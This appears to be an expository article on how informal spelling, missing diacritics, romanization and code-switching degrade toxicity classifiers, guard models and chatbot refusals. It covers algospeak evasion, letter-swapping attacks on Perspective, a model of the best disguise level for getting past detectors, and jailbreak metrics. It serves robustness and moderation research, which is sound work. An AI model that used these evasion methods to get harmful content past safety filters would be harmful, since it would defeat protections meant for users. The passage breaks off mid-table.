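# How missing diacritics, slang and informal spelling affect safety classifiers and refusals

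## Informal writing and the systems that screen it

A Vietnamese speaker who wants to ask a married couple "Do you two want to go out to the park today?" can type the question in at least three written forms, that is, three ways of spelling one message:

- Standard spelling: *Hôm nay hai vợ chồng có muốn đi chơi ở công viên không?*
- Without diacritics, the marks added to letters: *Hom nay hai vo chong co muon di choi o cong vien khong?*
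- In teencode, a youth spelling full of abbreviations and substituted letters: *Hn 2 vc mun dj choj oh cv hem?*

The teencode line is shortened from *Diacriticless Vietnamese, part 2*, a 2018 post on the linguistics blog Language Log. A commenter there says that Vietnamese teenagers have grown up texting like this and have no trouble with it.

Software may have more trouble with informal writing. Social platforms run toxicity classifiers, which label posts as hateful, offensive or clean. Companies that offer chatbots run guard models, which label a chatbot's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, and also train the chatbot to refuse some requests. Developers build and test most of these systems on standard spelling, so the same message can get a different verdict when it is written differently. The systems can block harmless messages or let harmful ones through.

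### Vietnamese marks and why people drop them

Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet with two kinds of marks. One kind makes separate letters, namely the vowels ă, â, ê, ô, ơ and ư and the consonant đ. The other shows tone, the pitch pattern of a syllable. *UIT-HWDB* (2022), a paper on reading Vietnamese handwriting, lists five tone marks (grave, acute, hook above, tilde and dot below), and a sixth tone has no mark. A vowel can carry one mark of each kind, as in ở, but never two of the same kind, a rule that *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) sets out formally. A plain "a" can therefore stand for 18 written letters (three vowels in six tones each), and so can a plain "o". Plain "e" and "u" can each stand for 12, "i" and "y" for six each, and "d" for two.

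*On the Use of Machine Translation-Based Approaches for Vietnamese Diacritic Restoration* (Pham, Pham and Le-Hong, 2017) cites a count in which 95% of Vietnamese words have diacritics and 80% of those become ambiguous without them.

People leave out Vietnamese diacritics largely because typing them takes work. An ordinary keyboard has no key for ở, so a writer using Telex, a common typing convention, presses o, w and r. Pham and colleagues give speed and unfamiliarity with such conventions as the reasons people omit diacritics. *A Combination of BERT and Transformer for Vietnamese Spelling Correction* (2024) adds that writers may forget to switch on the Vietnamese keyboard. According to a commenter on Language Log, even the Vietnamese government often texts announcements without any diacritics to every number in the country.

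Teencode saves keystrokes too (*vc* for *vợ chồng*, "husband and wife"), but some of it is meant to sound a certain way. *Hem*, for *không* ("not", or here the question word), copies a southern pronunciation. Quynh Dang, who explained the park sentence on the blog, uses it with close friends because it sounds friendly, but finds *j* for *i* annoying. Another commenter had heard that *j* was quicker to type on old phones and looks more like calligraphy. These are only a few people's impressions.

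Slang and missing diacritics often occur together, but either can occur alone. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the Vietnamese example *Nghe zui quá dô thôi*, "Sounds so fun, let's go in!" The writer spelled *vui* as *zui* and *vô* as *dô* to match their pronunciation, but kept every diacritic.

There are few good figures on how common informal writing is. Buaphet and colleagues compare social media datasets in which annotators rewrote informal words in standard form, changing 16% of words in the Vietnamese data, 7% in the English and 47% in the Indonesian. *Automatic Textual Normalization for Hate Speech Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports 6,131 non-standard tokens (words or symbols) among 33,988 in Vietnamese comments, or 18%, with *ko* for *không* the most frequent. That figure is high because the team first removed every comment that had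 no non-standard token. They started with 3,400 comments and ended with 2,181, so at most about 64% of the original comments contained one. Neither Vietnamese dataset gives the share of posts typed entirely without diacritics, but researchers treat such typing as routine. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of what models know about Vietnam's redrawn administrative map, repeats half of one set of 800 addresses without diacritics because users often type that way.

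### Other scripts, digits and mixed languages

Many speakers of Hindi, Bangla and Arabic go further and write their language in Latin letters instead of its standard script, a practice called romanization.

Hindi speakers often use the Latin alphabet online. Palakodety and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Annotation Efficient Language Identification from Weak Labels*, ran a language identifier over 6.18 million YouTube comments posted under Indian news videos in the 100 days before the 2019 general election. On channels aimed at four Hindi-speaking states, 58–76% of comments were in romanized Hindi and 10–30% were in Hindi written in Devanagari, its standard script. The ratio was about two to one in Rajasthan and more than seven to one in Madhya Pradesh. A model assigned the language labels, and people who comment on election news aren't a representative sample of Hindi writers, but only a very large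 error would reverse the order.

Poor keyboards can't fully explain why people write Hindi in Latin letters. Many Indian users strongly prefer Latin letters even when they have a fully working Devanagari keyboard, according to *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), a paper on Google's phone keyboard. All 22 of India's scheduled (constitutionally listed) languages have non-Latin official scripts, and people commonly write them in Latin letters too, yet *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) notes that large multilingual web collections mostly omit such text. Developers train language models on collections of this kind.

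Among comments from the 2020 lockdown, Palakodety and KhudaBukhsh found a plea for help in romanized Bangla that included the words *Amra 500jon Lok Bangalore atkie Achi* ("We are 500 people stuck in Bangalore"). Roughly 250 million people speak Bangla. In *Sentiment Analysis on Bangla and Romanized Bangla Text* (2016), 2,639 of 9,337 collected posts, or 28%, were in Latin letters. This share comes from one dataset, so it is weak evidence about Bangla writers in general. The paper attributes the form's popularity to ordinary QWERTY keyboards and notes that official announcements use it too. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) distinguishes six forms in use: standard, romanized, "Banglish", mixed with English, noisy and dialectal.

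Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. The digits stand for sounds that English and French lack, as in *7abibi* ("my love"). In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 189 speakers recruited through social media, personal contacts and research mailing lists. Among those who explained their views, the advantages mentioned most often were typing speed, easier switching between languages and suitability for casual texting. A few said they used it out of habit and felt guilty about it. Use seems to be falling. Ten Egyptian respondents had given up Arabizi, compared with at most one in each of the other four countries studied. Keleg and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent any country's population.

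Arabizi also has no standard spelling. For the word "old", 18 of 29 Tunisian answers were *9dim*, while 9 of 14 Lebanese answers were *adim*. Within a single country, participants produced an average of 3.8 to 6.6 different spellings per word. A developer who adds Arabizi to a training set is therefore adding the spellings of a particular group of writers. Keleg and colleagues recommend testing content moderation systems on data from several dialects.

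Code-switching, also called code-mixing, means using two or more languages in one message. *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies* (2021) gives the example *Delhi NCR may bhukamp?*, a question in mixed Hindi and English about an earthquake in the Delhi region. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) cites an estimate that 3.5% of tweets switch languages. The news site DT Next reported on a study of Hinglish, the Hindi–English mixture, which found that political posts on X mixed the two languages most, followed by posts about Bollywood and sports.

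### Habit and disguise

Some people change their spelling to get past moderation. This is a form of algospeak, wording that people understand but automated systems fail to detect. It can look exactly like ordinary informal writing. In *ViSoBERT*, a paper on a language model for Vietnamese social media, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2023) quote a comment that begins *d4y l4 vj du*, "this is an example". The writer is showing off teencode, an informal spelling style, but someone dodging a list of banned words might also replace *a* with 4.

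Researchers describe the motive for teencode differently. The 2024 spelling-correction paper defines it as teenagers encoding their text to hide information, while Dang's account emphasises sweetness and friendliness. Both may be right about different writers. *ViHOS* (2023), a dataset that marks the hateful words inside Vietnamese comments, separates three kinds of misspelling: accidentally missing marks, regional confusion between similar marks, and deliberate errors that mock an opponent's spelling or accent. Its annotators follow the same labelling rules for all three.

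A text classifier gives a careless writer and an evasive one the same result if they send the same message, because it works from the characters alone. A platform may have other clues outside the text, such as an account's history. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety filters for Bangla, which a changed written form can get past whether the user is an adversary or just writes as many speakers do every day.

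Treating odd spelling as suspicious in itself is a bad idea because harmless messages can contain it too. One commenter under the Language Log post said goodnight with *M cbi di ngu day*, roughly "I'm about to go to sleep". Written without its mark, *ngủ* ("sleep") becomes *ngu*, which means "stupid".

Someone who writes informally out of habit sends one version of a message, while someone trying to get past a screening system can try several spellings and keep whichever works. An error rate averaged over fixed spellings will therefore tend to understate how often the second person succeeds.

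### Where each system acts

Keyword filters are the simplest of the four systems. They compare a post with a list of banned strings, usually before the post appears. An exact-match filter that lists *không* will miss *ko*. Its operator could strip diacritics from both the list and the posts to catch more variants, but then a post containing *ngủ* ("sleep") would match the entry for *ngu* ("stupid").

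A toxicity classifier reads the whole post, before or after publication, and returns a label or a score. The platform then decides whether to hide the post, send it to a moderator or leave it up. Developers commonly start from a general language model and train it further on human-labelled comments. For Vietnamese, a standard set is ViHSD, which has 33,400 Facebook and YouTube comments labelled hate, offensive or clean. These comments are informal, but the underlying model was often trained on little such text. Nguyen and colleagues observe in their ViSoBERT paper that most earlier Vietnamese models learned from general sources such as news and Wikipedia, where teencode and missing diacritics are rare.

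Guard models check a user's prompt before a chatbot answers, and some also check the answer before the user sees it. Their training data is mostly English, and Kabir and colleagues note that smaller languages are often included only through machine translation. Machine translation normally produces standard spelling, so the data may not include the ways people actually type those languages.

Developers train the language model itself to refuse, using examples of requests it should decline. Its decision appears only in the text it writes, with no separate label. Both guard models and refusal training can lead to over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a harmless request. *BanglaVeilGuard* measures over-refusal alongside the reduction in unsafe answers.

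When a chatbot has an input guard as well as refusal training, a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer only if both fail. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the probability of this only if the failures are independent. With unusual spelling they may not be, because both systems process the same text, and a form that was rare in one training set was probably rare in the other.

### How studies count errors

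Suppose a guard model screens 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe, and passes the ones it labels safe to a chatbot. These counts are invented:

| Prompts | Guard says unsafe (blocked) | Guard says safe (passed on) | Passed on and answered | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 60 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 20 | 880 | 870 | 900 |

Precision is the share of the guard's "unsafe" labels that are correct: 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that it catches: 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

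F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 66.7% for the unsafe class and 96.7% for the safe class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, here 81.7%.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, would be 94%, which sounds much better because there are so many safe prompts. The same happens with real data. ViSoBERT reached 88.5% accuracy on ViHSD but only 68.8% macro-F1. About 83% of the training comments in that dataset are clean, so on data with the same proportions, a program that labeled everything clean would reach about 83% accuracy. Its macro-F1 would be only about 30%, because it would score zero on both hate and offensive comments.

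The unsafe-as-safe rate is the share of unsafe prompts that a system labels safe. If it labels 40 of 100 unsafe prompts safe, the rate is 40%. With only two labels, the rate equals 100% minus recall on the unsafe class. A system with several grades of harm can also lose recall by mistaking one grade for another, without labelling any unsafe prompt safe.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts counted as answered. In the table, the guard let through 40 of the 100 harmful prompts and the chatbot refused 30 of those, so the rate is 10%. A study that tested the chatbot only on those 40 would report 25% for the same behaviour. The guard also blocked 20 of the 900 safe prompts and the chatbot refused another 10, so the over-refusal rate is 3.3%.

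Attack success rates are the hardest of these figures to compare across studies. Kabir and colleagues use a similar measure, the harmful compliance rate, which counts prompts that no filter blocked and the model complied with. It excludes prompts that are merely offensive, while their unsafe-as-safe rate includes them, so the two rates have different denominators. The harmful compliance rate also depends on what counts as complying. In their study, two language models judged each response, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed in 81.9% of cases on whether the chatbot had behaved appropriately.

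To isolate the effect of spelling, a study needs the same prompts in each written form. If a safety classifier flags 60 of 100 unsafe prompts in standard spelling and 45 of the same 100 in romanized form, the 15-point drop comes from the rewriting. It comes from the spelling alone only if the rewriting kept the meaning.

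## What a changed spelling does to the text a model receives

A changed spelling can cause a wrong verdict in several ways, and the remedy depends on the cause. Dropping diacritics can make two different words look identical, so nobody can tell from the text alone which one the writer meant. The tokenizer can also split an unfamiliar spelling into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. Or the model may interpret the message correctly but still not treat it as harmful, because its safety training included few examples written that way. Deliberate disguise has a limit, because text that gets past a detector may also be unreadable to its intended audience.

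| Mechanism | What it predicts | Does more training data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Errors cluster on words that share an unmarked spelling; surrounding words reduce them | Only as far as context settles the meaning |
| Broken-up words | Harmless tasks suffer too, and more so where words split into more pieces | Yes |
| Training mismatch | The model still understands harmful requests but refuses fewer of them | Yes, if the safety data includes that written form |
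| Limit on disguise | As alteration grows, detectors flag less and readers understand less | Yes, by leaving less room between the two |

### How software removes marks

Sometimes the writer types every mark and the software drops them. Many programs clean text before a model receives it, and Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, describe the usual way of deleting diacritics. It relies on Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and often allows two encodings of a marked letter. An é can be a single character, or a plain e followed by a "combining" accent that the screen draws above it. The program first converts all letters to the second kind, a step called decomposition, and then deletes every combining mark. Vietnamese letters go through the two steps like this:

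| Letter | After decomposition | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ủ | u + hook above | u |
| ữ | u + horn + tilde | u |
| ậ | a + dot below + circumflex | a |
| đ | đ | đ |

Stripping diacritics leaves đ unchanged because Unicode treats its bar as part of the letter, not as a separate mark. The same is true of Polish ł and Scandinavian ø. *Đi ngủ* ("go to sleep") therefore becomes *đi ngu*, which hardly anyone would type, since a hurried writer types *di ngu*. Testing a classifier on realistic unmarked Vietnamese requires an extra step that changes đ to d. Both *ViAdminShift* and *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (Ha, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) include this step. Gorman and Pinter mention a more aggressive method that would also work. It drops the mark from the letter's official name, so "Latin small letter L with stroke" becomes "Latin small letter L", and the name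 of đ follows the same pattern.

Stripping diacritics is common. The text normalizers in a popular Hugging Face software library use the two-step procedure. GreekBERT, a language model for Greek, was trained on text with all diacritics removed, which erases the difference between νόμος ("law") and νομός ("county"). Google also trained the original "uncased" versions of BERT, its influential 2018 language model, on stripped text. A Vietnamese toxicity classifier with a component that strips diacritics would receive *ngủ* ("sleep") and *ngu* ("stupid") as the same word, even if the user had typed the diacritics correctly.

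Gorman and Pinter recommend converting all text to one consistent encoding and keeping the diacritics. The two encodings of é look identical on screen, but an ordinary string comparison treats them as different, so a keyword filter that lists *ngủ* in one encoding will miss it in the other. In their test of software that analyses the grammar of Hindi sentences, consistent encoding raised the score only slightly, from 87.09 to 87.38, but the conversion takes almost no effort.

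Unicode normalization leaves some harmless differences in place. Vietnamese writers follow two conventions for placing the tone mark in syllables with *oa*, *oe* or *uy*, and *hòa* and *hoà* remain different strings after normalization. *ViAdminShift* used its own rule to unify these spellings, along with different kinds of dash, and this changed only 147 of the 121,324 labels in its scoring (about 0.1%).

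If diacritics are stripped first, a classifier gives the same verdict on the marked and unmarked versions of a message, provided the bar of đ is removed too. In an opinion piece, Gorman and Pinter accept that some applications may benefit from stripping. For moderation, though, the drawbacks look as serious as they do with keyword filters.

### When two words become one

Suppose a platform has 100 messages, of which 20 contain *ngu* ("stupid") and 80 contain *ngủ* ("sleep"). These counts are invented. With the marks in place, the spelling identifies the word. After diacritic removal all 100 messages contain *ngu*, and the word alone gives a 20% chance of an insult. Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

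H = −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

Before the removal it was zero. A classifier that sees only this word and flags a message when the chance of an insult reaches 50% will flag none of them, missing all 20 insults. Lowering the threshold to 20% would catch all 20 but also flag the 80 messages about sleep. More training examples would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

Neighbouring words can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose *di* ("go", from *đi*) comes directly before the word in 72 of the 80 messages about sleep and in 2 of the 20 insults. That leaves 26 messages without *di*, of which 18, or 69%, are insults. A classifier that has learned this cue will flag those 26, catching 18 of the 20 insults and wrongly flagging 8 harmless messages. The cue lowers the average uncertainty to about 0.36 bits. A classifier can learn from training data which cues matter, but the data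 can't remove the uncertainty that remains after the classifier has used every cue in the message.

In real Vietnamese, an unmarked word can have more than two candidates. Nguyen and colleagues' ViSoBERT paper lists five marked forms of *ngu* (*ngú*, *ngù*, *ngụ*, *ngủ* and *ngũ*), not counting forms with ư. Context still settles most cases, at least in edited prose. Pham and colleagues trained a translation system to restore the marks in unmarked news text, and it got 97.3% of words right. Their test sentences averaged about 24 words, so if the errors fell independently, only about half of the sentences would be entirely correct. Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, which would make the true share higher. A three-word comment provides much less context than a news sentence, and its neighbouring words have lost their marks too. Gorman and Pinter cite a far worse result for Vietnamese,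 a word error rate above 40%, which is hard to reconcile with 97% accuracy.

Some sentences stay ambiguous however good the diacritics restoration system is. Pham and colleagues give the example *Co ay rat dam dang*, which can mean "She is very capable" (*Cô ấy rất đảm đang*) or "She is very lustful" (*Cô ấy rất dâm đãng*). Both readings are grammatical, and the second could well be harassment. Annotators also checked every word that a Czech restoration system had apparently got wrong. *Diacritics Restoration using BERT with Analysis on Czech language* (2021) reports that 19% of these "errors" were plausible alternatives, and that in another 25% the system was right and the reference text was wrong.

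The amount of ambiguity depends on the language and the length of the text. About 80% of marked Vietnamese words become ambiguous without their marks. Place names are longer, so they are ambiguous less often. In *ViAdminShift*, 17.5% of the old wards share their unmarked name with a ward that is spelled differently. *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text* (2018) covers Yorùbá, a West African language that also marks tone. It reports that 85% of the words in one training collection had diacritics, but only 32% of the distinct unmarked spellings had two or more marked forms. The Vietnamese and Yorùbá percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the languages.

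A human moderator who sees only the comment, without its diacritics, has the same problem as the software. People do better partly because they know who is writing to whom and what came before. A platform can give its classifier some of this context, such as the comment the user replied to, and this may help more than another million training examples.

Teencode usually loses less information than removing diacritics does. *Ko* nearly always means *không* ("not"), so a reader or a short dictionary can recover the standard word. If lost information explains the damage, removing diacritics should do more damage than teencode. But finding that difference would not prove the explanation right, because removing diacritics also changes far more text. In the tests by Ha and colleagues, it altered 98.1% of the inputs and required edits equal to 18.3% of their characters, compared with 61.7% and 2.1%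 for teencode. To isolate the effect of lost information, an experiment would have to compare changes of similar size.

### How unfamiliar spellings break into pieces

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces, which come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building the vocabulary, starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words and spellings are split into several. A misspelling such as "teh" can get its own token if it is frequent enough in the text used to build the vocabulary.

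Nguyen and colleagues show how two Vietnamese models split a teencode comment that begins *d4y l4 vj du*. The tokenizer of PhoBERT, a model trained on Wikipedia and news, splits the comment into 16 pieces. The tokenizer they built for ViSoBERT from social media comments splits it into 12.

| As typed | Standard spelling | PhoBERT | ViSoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| d4y | đây ("this") | d · 4 · y | d · 4 · y |
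| l4 | là ("is") | l · 4 | l · 4 |
| vj du | ví dụ ("example") | v · j · du | vj · du |
| cko | cho ("for") | ck · o | cko |
| mot | một ("a") | mo · t | mot |
| cau | câu ("sentence") | cau | cau |
| teencode | teencode | te · en · code | teen · code |

PhoBERT's vocabulary has 64,000 entries and ViSoBERT's has about 15,000, but the larger vocabulary is no advantage here because how a tokenizer splits a word depends on which spellings its vocabulary contains. Even ViSoBERT's social media tokenizer has no single token for *d4y* or *l4*, perhaps because writers use digits in too many different ways for any one combination to become common.

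Text without diacritics also breaks into smaller pieces. In a comment asking where somebody bought a toy, PhoBERT's tokenizer splits *choi* (*chơi*, "play") into *cho · i* and *dau* (*đâu*, "where") into *d · au*. With diacritics, each word is a single piece. Nguyen and colleagues' own examples show that the tokenizer can encode comments without diacritics, although they write that it cannot.

Removing diacritics from the same comment also turns both *đồ* ("thing") and *đó* ("that") into *do*, which is a single token in both vocabularies and a real Vietnamese word ("because of"). The model then receives a familiar token that stands for the wrong word. Counting tokens would therefore miss some of the damage that removing diacritics does.

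Tokenizers have trouble with unusual forms of words, and in some languages the unusual form is the one with diacritics. Arabic and Hebrew writers normally leave out vowel marks, and Gorman and Pinter found that a fully marked Arabic sentence took 62 tokens in the tokenizer of Meta's LLaMA model but only 28 without the marks. A Spanish sentence went from 63 tokens to 62. Gorman and Pinter also cite a study in which a medical language model did better on Romanian terms without diacritics, which is how people usually type them.

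*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of tokenizer matters by training 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. Native speakers altered easy questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish in realistic ways, and the score is the relative drop in the models' accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. The average drop was 0.31 for text typed on a foreign keyboard or in Latin letters, and 0.44 for changes to diacritics. For typos and similar noise, it was 0.21 in the other languages and 0.15 in English.

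Much of the diacritics result concerns Farsi marks that writers may include or leave out. Because the text is correct either way, such a large drop is easier to explain by unfamiliarity than by ambiguity. A tokenizer that works on single bytes did slightly better than average on noise (0.18) but no better on diacritics (0.44). Adding parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) helped little. Versions of one model with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The questions were not about safety, and all 14 models were base models, which lack the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

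The same text can be split into tokens in many ways, and two groups have tested what happens when the letters stay the same and only the splits change. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that three assistant models kept 93%, 88% and 73% of their usual performance across 20 English benchmarks when the text was split at random. Base models also grasped much of the meaning, but they treated the odd splits as misspellings and imitated them, which produced gibberish. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to matter, because the assistant models had learned to answer fluently whatever the question looked like.

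English is a favourable case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar tests in 27 languages. Performance fell by about 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 10% in Gemma-3-12B. The Llama model lost only 12% in the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, though the two groups used different benchmarks. Performance fell more in languages whose words already split into many pieces. The main comparison leaves out Bengali, Tamil and several other languages because one tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters, so the averages may not describe the languages with the worst problem.

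This kind of damage can be repaired because a fragmented word still has all its letters, and the model only has to learn to put them together. Ghosh and Jyothi trained the models further on text cut in varied ways, which made them much less sensitive to the cuts. Training on English alone also helped with other languages.

Fragmentation should make a model worse at harmless tasks as well as less safe. If a model answers ordinary questions in teencode as well as it does in standard spelling but refuses fewer harmful requests, the tokenizer is probably not the main cause.

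### Understood but not refused

Language models first learn from enormous text collections that include plenty of informal writing. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, mostly in standard spelling. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in romanized Hindi or teencode without having learned to refuse it. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, called this "mismatched generalization" and warned that it could get worse in larger models unless their safety training also broadened.

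Testing the idea requires measuring, for each harmful request, whether the model understood it and whether it refused. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants that process sound and images, names the four possible combinations.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | Ideal guard | Alignment gap |
| **Not understood** | Reflexive refusal | Comprehension gap |

Google's Gemini-3-flash-preview understood 70.7% of the harmful requests yet answered half, and most of its unsafe responses fell into the alignment gap. None of the open-source models understood more than about half of the requests. A refusal rate alone wouldn't show this difference. The study didn't vary spelling, but its scheme would work well for testing the effect of spelling. The mismatch hypothesis predicts that an unusual written form will move requests from "ideal guard" to "alignment gap". If the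 spelling simply confused the model, requests would move to the bottom row instead.

The clearest evidence comes from speech. *SpeechJBB* (2026) compared spoken requests in one language with code-switched ones, using matched sets of harmless and harmful requests. Code-switching reduced compliance with harmless requests from 70.9% to 55.7% and increased off-topic or uncomprehending replies to them from 4.6% to 16.7%. The study counted a harmful request as successful only if the reply contained harmful content on the right topic. A model that misunderstood the request could not produce such a reply, so confusion alone should have lowered the success rate, but the rate rose from 16.4% to 20.9%.

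This is hard to explain without some mismatch between what the models can understand and what they have learned to refuse. However, the rise is only 4.5 points. The effect may also be much larger or smaller for typed text, because speech models have to recognise the words first.

Results from Bangla only partly fit the mismatch hypothesis. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested whether models could explain derogatory words and whether they repeated them. Models passed the comprehension test 97% of the time in English and 89% in Bangla, but they repeated the offensive word about equally often in both languages, and the failure rate stayed near or above 85% wherever they could still parse the text. The paper concludes that safe behaviour does not follow from understanding, which agrees with one half of the hypothesis. The other half is that safety training works better in the forms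 it covers, but English had no advantage here. The failure rates were so high that a difference had little room to appear, and repeating a word while explaining it isn't always harmful.

The obvious repair is to add informal text to the safety training, which should work better here than for merged words because the model already understands the text. But no dataset will contain every spelling used by, for example, Arabizi writers, so the repair depends largely on whether a model that learns to refuse in a few informal spellings will also refuse in others. The model's behaviour gives only indirect evidence on this, and researchers have also begun to look for the refusal decision inside the model.

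### How far a writer can disguise a message

Someone who alters a message to escape moderation still wants people to read it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turn this into a formal model. Start with a text θ and alter it to a degree d, where zero means no change. Two quantities then depend on d:

- Understandability, U(d), is the expected share of readers in a given community who recover the intended meaning. Alterations that change the meaning count as zero.
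- Detectability, D(d), is the probability that a moderation system flags the altered text.

Both should fall as d rises. The model describes the fall in understanding as an S-shaped curve:

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the degree of alteration at which half of the readers still understand, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. Readers who share more background with the writer have a larger β. The "individual majority understandable modulation" of a text, or IMUM, is the smallest d at which fewer than half of the readers understand it. Averaging this over many texts gives the MUM. The evasive writer wants readers to understand and the system not to notice, and so chooses the d that maximises

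U(d) × (1 − D(d))

With invented numbers, let both curves have α = 1.5, and let the halfway point be 4 for readers and 2 for the detector:

| Degree of alteration | Readers understand | Detector flags | Product U × (1 − D) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 81.8% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 18.2% | 1.1% | 18.0% |

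The writer does best at 3, just before most readers stop understanding the text. If the detector improves until its curve matches the readers' curve, the product becomes U × (1 − U), which can never exceed 25%. Better detection of altered text therefore pushes the writer towards forms that fewer people can read, but even a detector as good as the audience would miss some of it.

Fillies and colleagues tested seven language models on 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. A researcher altered each sentence in seven ways, each to five degrees, making 700 variants. The models judged whether each variant was misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration method, and reconstruction fell in 33.

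The main exceptions were the changes closest to ordinary informal spelling. Swapping characters within a word, or respelling it by sound, barely affected most of the models. GPT-4o-mini flagged more than 80% of the sentences even at the highest degree of character swapping. Fillies and colleagues attribute this to how well known such substitutions are. In English, at least, simple respelling may do little to hide toxicity from a modern language model, although a small toxicity classifier with less varied training could do worse.

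Code words had a much larger effect, but they reduced both detection and reconstruction of the original words. For all seven models, the fitted curves put the halfway point for reconstruction below the one for detection, so the models failed to reconstruct the original words while still flagging most of the sentences. If people read as these models do, there would be no useful range in which a message is readable but undetected. However, people who know the code would read it better, and the experiment had no human readers. It also covered only one language and one topic, so the shape of the trade-off is better supported than any particular threshold.

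The limit protects a platform least where people write informally every day. Vietnamese teenagers have a large β because they have used teencode for years, while a detector built on news text may fail after a few substitutions. They can then write messages that their friends read easily but the detector misses.

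## Experiments with altered spellings in English, Chinese and Korean

Researchers have measured the effect of spelling on toxicity classifiers since 2017, first in English and later in Chinese and Korean. They respell messages whose correct labels are known, try to keep the meaning the same, and compare a classifier's outputs on the original and respelled versions. A program usually does the respelling, so researchers can easily produce thousands of matched pairs, but the program may change the meaning or create spellings that nobody uses.

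### Altered meanings and artificial misspellings

A program that imitates typos can change a sentence's meaning, for example by turning "dumb" into "dub", so a classifier that stops flagging the sentence hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Perturbations in the Wild* and point out that earlier experiments generally assumed, without checking, that the altered text kept its meaning.

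Having people check altered sentences removes many of them from a test set. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) inserted one misspelling that real people had used into each of 2,120 English sentences, then paid crowd workers to compare each result with the original. They dropped 413 sentences because workers failed to pick out the altered word. The workers accepted 1,339 of the remaining 1,707, or 78%, as good substitutes. Without this step, failures on the 22% they rejected would have counted against the classifiers.

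To see how realistic machine-made misspellings are, Le and colleagues generated every respelling that three earlier programs could produce for about 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million news comments. Only 7% of the respellings from TextBugger, a program known for imitating human typos, appeared there. For the other two programs, the share was below 0.3%. TextBugger did better in a narrower check on Reddit, where at least 50 different commenters had used 52% of its respellings of five common swearwords.

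The team then collected more than 600,000 real variants from 18 million sentences. Their method gives each word a code for its approximate sound and groups spellings that share a code and differ by only a few letters. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a searchable database of such spellings, has more than 2 million entries. Ye and colleagues note that grouping by sound wrongly treats "maim" and "mam" as variants of one word. It also can't find code words or emoji, which needn't sound like the words they replace.

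### English: from Perspective to language models

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how toxic a comment is. In February 2017, soon after Perspective launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues misspelled or added punctuation to the insulting words in nine insulting phrases from its demonstration website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. "It's stupid and wrong" dropped from 89% to 17% when they swapped two letters of "stupid". "It's not stupid and wrong", correctly spelled, still scored 83%. The score evidently depended much more on recognising particular words than on what the sentence meant.

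Nine phrases are too few to establish an error rate, especially as the attack consisted of trying changes until one worked. Hosseini and colleagues also found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings. Jigsaw later improved Perspective. When Ye and colleagues rescored two of the nine altered phrases in 2022, one score had risen from 20% to 88% and the other from 13% to 86%. These two scores don't show how well Perspective handled new misspellings, since published examples are the easiest to fix.

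*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is broader, with 3,728 short English sentences sorted into 29 tests. Five of the tests cover hateful sentences with unusual spelling. The sentences are artificial, but the labels are very reliable because five annotators judged every sentence, and the team kept only those on which at least four agreed with the intended label. The table gives the percentage of hateful sentences caught by Perspective and by two BERT classifiers trained on different collections of labelled tweets.

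| Hateful sentences with | Perspective | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 88.7 | 69.9 | 58.6 |
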